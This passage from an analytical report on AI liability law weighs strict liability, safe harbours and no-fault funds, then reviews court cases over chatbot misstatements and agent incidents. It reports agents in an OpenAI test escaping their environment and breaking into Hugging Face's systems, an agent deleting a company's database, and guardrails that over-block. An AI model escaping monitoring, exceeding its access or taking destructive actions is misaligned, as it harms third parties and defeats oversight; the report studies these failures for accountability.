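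Strict liability puts that loss on the company, which may also know more about how to prevent it. Suppose an agent handles a million refunds a year and one in 1,000 goes wrong, costing customers $100 each time, or $100,000 a year. A better check would halve the loss, saving $50,000. If the check costs $40,000, reasonable care requires it, but under negligence the customers have to prove that it was available and worth the price. Under strict liability the company pays for the errors, so it has a reason to find and buy the check. If the check costs $60,000, neither rule gives the company a reason to buy it, but under strict liability the company still has to compensate the customers.

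Strict liability also makes it less risky for a company to record its own misses, since a claimant doesn't need to prove what the company knew. Ohm considers existing tort law flexible enough to cover many new situations, but still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The drawback is that a developer may respond by blocking too much. The developer would pay for every harmful action its guardrail missed, while users would bear much of the burden of false blocks. An agent that refuses most requests would attract few claims, though customers might eventually leave. A negligence rule can create the same pressure, but it lets the developer defend a less strict threshold as reasonable.

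A middle course still requires fault but makes it easier to prove. Haykel suggests that courts could presume a developer liable if the claimant shows that the harm resulted from a departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice. Where no such standards exist, the developer could rebut the presumption by proving that it had installed and maintained reasonable safeguards. The rationale is that developers control the system's design and can often prevent harm more cheaply than users can.

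Safe harbours offer protection from liability in return for specified precautions. Haykel describes two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813 would let private organisations audit and certify developers, and certified developers would have a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. The federal RISE Act would protect developers from liability for errors when licensed professionals use their products, if the developers publish detailed documentation and avoid reckless or fraudulent conduct. According to MultiState, some state proposals would protect companies that follow risk-management practices such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework.

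A safe harbour gives companies more certainty and can encourage them to disclose their safety practices. But Haykel warns that private certifiers would depend on developers for business and might compete by being lenient. Audits could also become outdated within weeks or months, and developers with weak safeguards could choose not to take part.

A certificate based on public prompts could protect a company from liability even if its guard performs badly against new attacks. In Young's experiment, Qwen3Guard did far worse on new prompts than on public ones. A certifier that ignored task success could also approve an agent that refuses everything.

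Haykel's third option is a no-fault fund, which would compensate victims quickly without deciding who was to blame. The EU directive allows member states to use or create compensation schemes, preferably without public money, when there is no liable company or none that can pay. A fund could compensate victims in the cases Weil describes, but it would encourage better guardrails only if companies whose agents cause more harm had to pay more into it.

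## How guardrails have figured in incidents and court cases

Courts have so far applied liability rules mainly to AI systems that produce text. Four of the cases below have led to rulings, three on chatbots and one on Google's AI search summaries. The lawsuits over agents that take actions are still at the allegation stage.

### Polite advice about a refund the airline did not offer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned an answer given by the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother died in November 2022, had asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who "have already travelled" could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which said the policy did not cover claims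 made after the trip.

Moffatt bought flights to Toronto and back, applied for the refund within the 90 days, and was still asking for the money in February 2023. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its statements accurate. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what a chatbot told customers. The tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct terms were on the linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained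 why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. It awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

The Air Canada decision does not mention guardrails, and the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. A check for harmful content would have passed the chatbot's courteous answer. To catch the mistake, a check would have had to compare the answer with the airline's policy.

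The airline disputed the size of the refund but also produced no evidence of the correct bereavement fare, so the tribunal assumed that any such evidence would not have helped the airline. A company that claims to have tested its chatbot but doesn't produce the results could face a similar inference.

### Warnings that the reader had seen

In May 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. ChatGPT had invented the accusation. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

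Warnings were the safeguards that mattered most. According to OpenAI's court filing, a notice below the text box told users that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", and users received another warning when they logged in. According to a commentary from AEI, a think tank, ChatGPT had also told Riehl that it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the complaint was filed. He kept asking and got the false account. The ABA Journal reports that he established within about an hour and a half that it was untrue, and he never published it.

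*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three grounds for the ruling. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating facts about Walters, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and his claim for damages failed. Any one of these would have been enough, so the ruling doesn't establish that warnings alone protect a company.

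Walters's side argued that OpenAI was at fault because a prudent company would not release a chatbot that makes up damaging statements. According to *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, the court rejected this argument because finding a company negligent merely for releasing a chatbot it knows can make mistakes would amount to strict liability.

As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. OpenAI's work to reduce errors helped its defence on this point. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, reads the decision as implying that such work rules out actual malice. If later courts adopted that reading, a developer with a weak accuracy check could be as well protected as one with a good check.

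Goldman also warns that references to industry standards invite expensive disputes over what the standards are and whether the defendant should have adopted newer methods that work better.

The reasoning about warnings would be hard to apply to an agent. Riehl had time to read the warnings and check the story before he published anything, but if the refund agent pays the wrong person, nobody reads a warning between the model's mistake and the payment.

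### A search summary that users could have checked

Google relied on a similar argument in Germany and lost. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete suggested, received an AI-written summary above the search results. One version began with a statement that the shop was known for dubious business practices, and both linked it to unrelated companies. The first source cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

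The publisher and its subsidiary complained to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to the address they had used and referred the companies to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court, LG München I (2026), largely granted a preliminary injunction against Google, which could face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order. German courts normally hold search engines responsible for other people's web pages only after someone points out an obvious violation. The court found that this protection did not apply because the statements in Google's summary were Google's own. The summary presented conclusions in its own words and included claims that appeared in none of the linked pages.

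Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI answers blindly. The court answered that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it with more research. The summary made sense on its own and showed no sign of being unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

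The court also said that Google could check each summary against the web pages it was based on, using automated controls if necessary. It left open whether Google should have to do this only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and Google still had not made the comparison. Google also had not shown that it, or its AI, had checked the most damaging claims in any way.

Even good records of such a check might not have helped Google in court. The publishers could win this kind of injunction even if Google hadn't been careless, as long as the statements were false and Google was responsible for them. Testing would be more useful to Google for preventing false summaries than for defending them in court.

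By the time of the hearing, Google's system was producing different summaries, including one that told readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company. The court still saw a risk that the old claims would return, because Google could not rule that out and had not given a binding promise. Even after 100 harmless summaries in a row, the false claims could still appear in up to about 3 percent of searches.

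Google plans to appeal the ruling and says the "vast majority" of its summaries are accurate, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). Even if that is true, many people may still be harmed. If 99.9 percent of a billion summaries were accurate, a million would contain errors. Google also repeated its argument that people can verify the answers, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026).

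These three cases all involved a false statement that someone could have checked:

| | Air Canada | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Refund terms | An accusation of embezzlement | Links to scams |
| Who sued | The user who relied on it | The person it described | The companies it described |
| Warning to the user | None mentioned in the decision | Several | None in the summary itself |
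| Did the user check? | No | Yes | Not at issue |
| Must the company be careless? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Result | Damages | OpenAI won | Injunction, not yet final |

The results may differ because the claimants had to prove different things, not because the courts disagree about warnings. Walters had to show fault, and the only known reader of the false statement had disproved it. The German publishers did not have to show fault or that any reader believed the summary.

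### Missing safeguards as a design defect

A company can also face a claim for leaving out a safeguard. Such a claim was part of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 following months of conversations with chatbots on the Character.AI app.

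The May 2025 order decided only whether her claims could go ahead. At that stage a court treats the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the order does not establish what happened or why.

The defendants argued that the app was a service and therefore outside product liability. Courts generally don't treat ideas and expressions as products, which could exclude claims about what the chatbots wrote, such as their remarks about suicide. But Garcia also objected to the app's design, alleging that it didn't confirm users' ages, had no way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The court held that the app was a product to the extent that her claims arose from defects like these.

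Three of those four alleged defects are missing safeguards, including a content filter. The court reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects. By this reasoning, a claimant can base a product claim on a missing output check even though the harm came through words. A defendant could reply that such a claim is about the words, and the court didn't specify exactly where the boundary between the two kinds of claim lies. The claimant's argument should be easier to make when an agent sends money or deletes files, since a payment is not an idea or an expression.

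The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbots' output as speech. The court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. If a later court held that it was, laws requiring companies to filter it would have to meet a stricter constitutional standard.

The order also shows how an earlier safety decision can become evidence against a company. Garcia alleged that Google had refused in 2021 to release a chatbot built by Character.AI's future founders, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that Google employees had warned that users might read too much into what such a chatbot said. The court cited allegations like these when it found that the defendants could owe a duty to reduce the risk. It let the negligence, failure-to-warn and deceptive-practices claims proceed and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

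The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether an age check or a content filter would have prevented the death.

### A flag that did not end the conversation

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's moderation system flagged messages in his conversations with ChatGPT but did not stop the conversations. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot repeatedly directed him to seek help.

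If the allegation is true, the moderation system worked as an evaluator rather than a guardrail, so even perfect recall would not have protected anyone. The flags would also be evidence that OpenAI had the information it needed to act, but the family would still have to prove that doing so would have prevented the death.

Blocking a message from someone in distress could cut that person off from help, so it may not be the right response. A flag could instead trigger a reply written for a crisis, an alert to a trained person or, for a child, a message to a parent. A test that records only whether the check flagged the message would give the same score whether the system then took one of these steps or did nothing.

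Repeated flags are also stronger evidence than a single flag. Suppose a check wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless messages. In a conversation of 300 harmless messages, the chance of at least one false flag is about 95 percent (1 − 0.99^300), so one flag is weak evidence of harm. If the errors were independent, the chance of 20 or more false flags would be less than one in a billion. In practice the errors are related, since someone writing a sad novel might repeatedly trigger the same mistake. Even so, a system that judges each message separately misses the evidence it could get by counting flags across the whole conversation.

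Other families have sued over chatbots, and California courts are coordinating some of the cases. The National Law Review predicts that the main dispute will be over documents, as plaintiffs seek internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. These documents could finally give courts measured results to consider.

### Agents tested without their usual safeguards

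Two pending lawsuits arise from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September over the Hugging Face hack. LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part in the hack, according to *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (ABC News, 2026). It blames OpenAI's decisions to disable the agents' cyber guardrails and to give them tasks they could not solve as intended, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026).

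The second decision matters because of how developers score agents. If an agent can't complete a task by permitted means, a test that measures only task success would reward it for using means that aren't permitted. The court will have to determine whether this explains what the agents did in July.

LASST also has to address what OpenAI's staff knew. It alleges that they caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", the latter meaning that they deliberately avoided finding out. The decision to switch off guardrails is useful evidence for this because a person made it before the agents acted. California's AB 316 rules out the defence that the agents acted on their own.

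LASST, which was not the victim of the break-in, sued under California's unfair competition law. The law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property, and LASST argues that responding to the incident diverted its work and resources. It seeks an injunction against such practices, not compensation.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a second suit, *People of the State of California v. OpenAI Foundation*. It alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards in its released models but "deliberately omits or removes these protections" while training and experimenting with them. Testing the released product would therefore measure little of the risk from the company's research.

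A developer can have a good reason to test a model without safeguards, because a model that refuses every dangerous task doesn't show what it could do if someone got around the refusals. During such a test, the developer has to rely on other protections, chiefly an environment the agents can't leave and monitoring that detects attempts to escape.

The complaint alleges that both were inadequate. It describes an attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days, and says OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had left the test environment. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its test environments as secure. This accusation is similar to saying that a vendor exaggerated a guardrail's recall, except that OpenAI was describing its own laboratory.

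According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of test runs. Eighty incidents would be 0.8 percent of 10,000 runs but only 0.0008 percent of ten million. For the people whose systems an agent enters, though, the number and severity of the incidents matter more than the rate.

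OpenAI did not immediately respond to ABC News's questions about the LASST suit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, says that the news site CyberScoop had asked the company for comment on the state's suit. The complaint includes part of OpenAI's account, in which the company learned of the loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack. If that is true, it is harder to prove that OpenAI knew about the access while it was happening, but easier to prove that its monitoring was inadequate.

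### A deleted database

An agent can also do serious damage without an attacker, a dangerous test or a harmful request. In April 2026, an agent working on an ordinary task deleted a database belonging to PocketOS, a software company.

A check on text would miss this kind of accident, because the harm happens in a tool call. A tool-call guardrail could inspect the deletion first, but the command's name may not be enough to judge it correctly, because a command routinely used to delete a test database would be disastrous if run on the database customers depend on. The guardrail would need to check which database the call affects, whether a separate backup exists, and whether the task requires a deletion.

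More simply, the company can give the agent credentials that don't permit deletions, or the harness can hold every deletion until a person approves it. Neither precaution depends on a guard model's judgement. Suppose each approval costs $2 of an employee's time, one proposed deletion in 10,000 would destroy live data, and the loss would be $500,000. The expected loss is $50 per deletion, far more than the $2 approval, so under Learned Hand's test a company that skipped the approval step would be careless. The approval helps only if the request clearly names the database, because an employee who sees just the word "delete" may approve it out of habit.

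The EU's new product liability rules would not cover this kind of loss to a company, and the company's contract with the agent's supplier might limit how much it could recover.

### What the cases leave out

Four rulings are too few to show how courts will treat guardrails, and none sets a firm rule. A small-claims tribunal decided the Air Canada case, a trial court decided the Walters case, the Florida order assumed that the allegations were true, and the German injunction is preliminary and open to appeal. The rulings also apply the laws of three countries. None of them depended on a guardrail's measured recall or false-block rate, so they don't show how much weight a court would give the test results that developers publish.

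Settlements keep some of the best evidence off the public record. A trial in Garcia's case might have produced expert testimony on what an age check or content filter would have changed. Companies may be most willing to settle when their internal records look bad. If so, the cases that reach judgment would make their safeguards look better than they are.

Lawsuits also over-represent failures. The earlier guardrail that received 10,000 messages caught 95 of the 100 harmful ones, and only the 5 it missed could lead to a lawsuit over harm. A much worse guardrail that caught only 50 would look the same in any single case. The 198 customers whose harmless messages the first guardrail blocked would rarely sue, because each lost too little to justify the cost.
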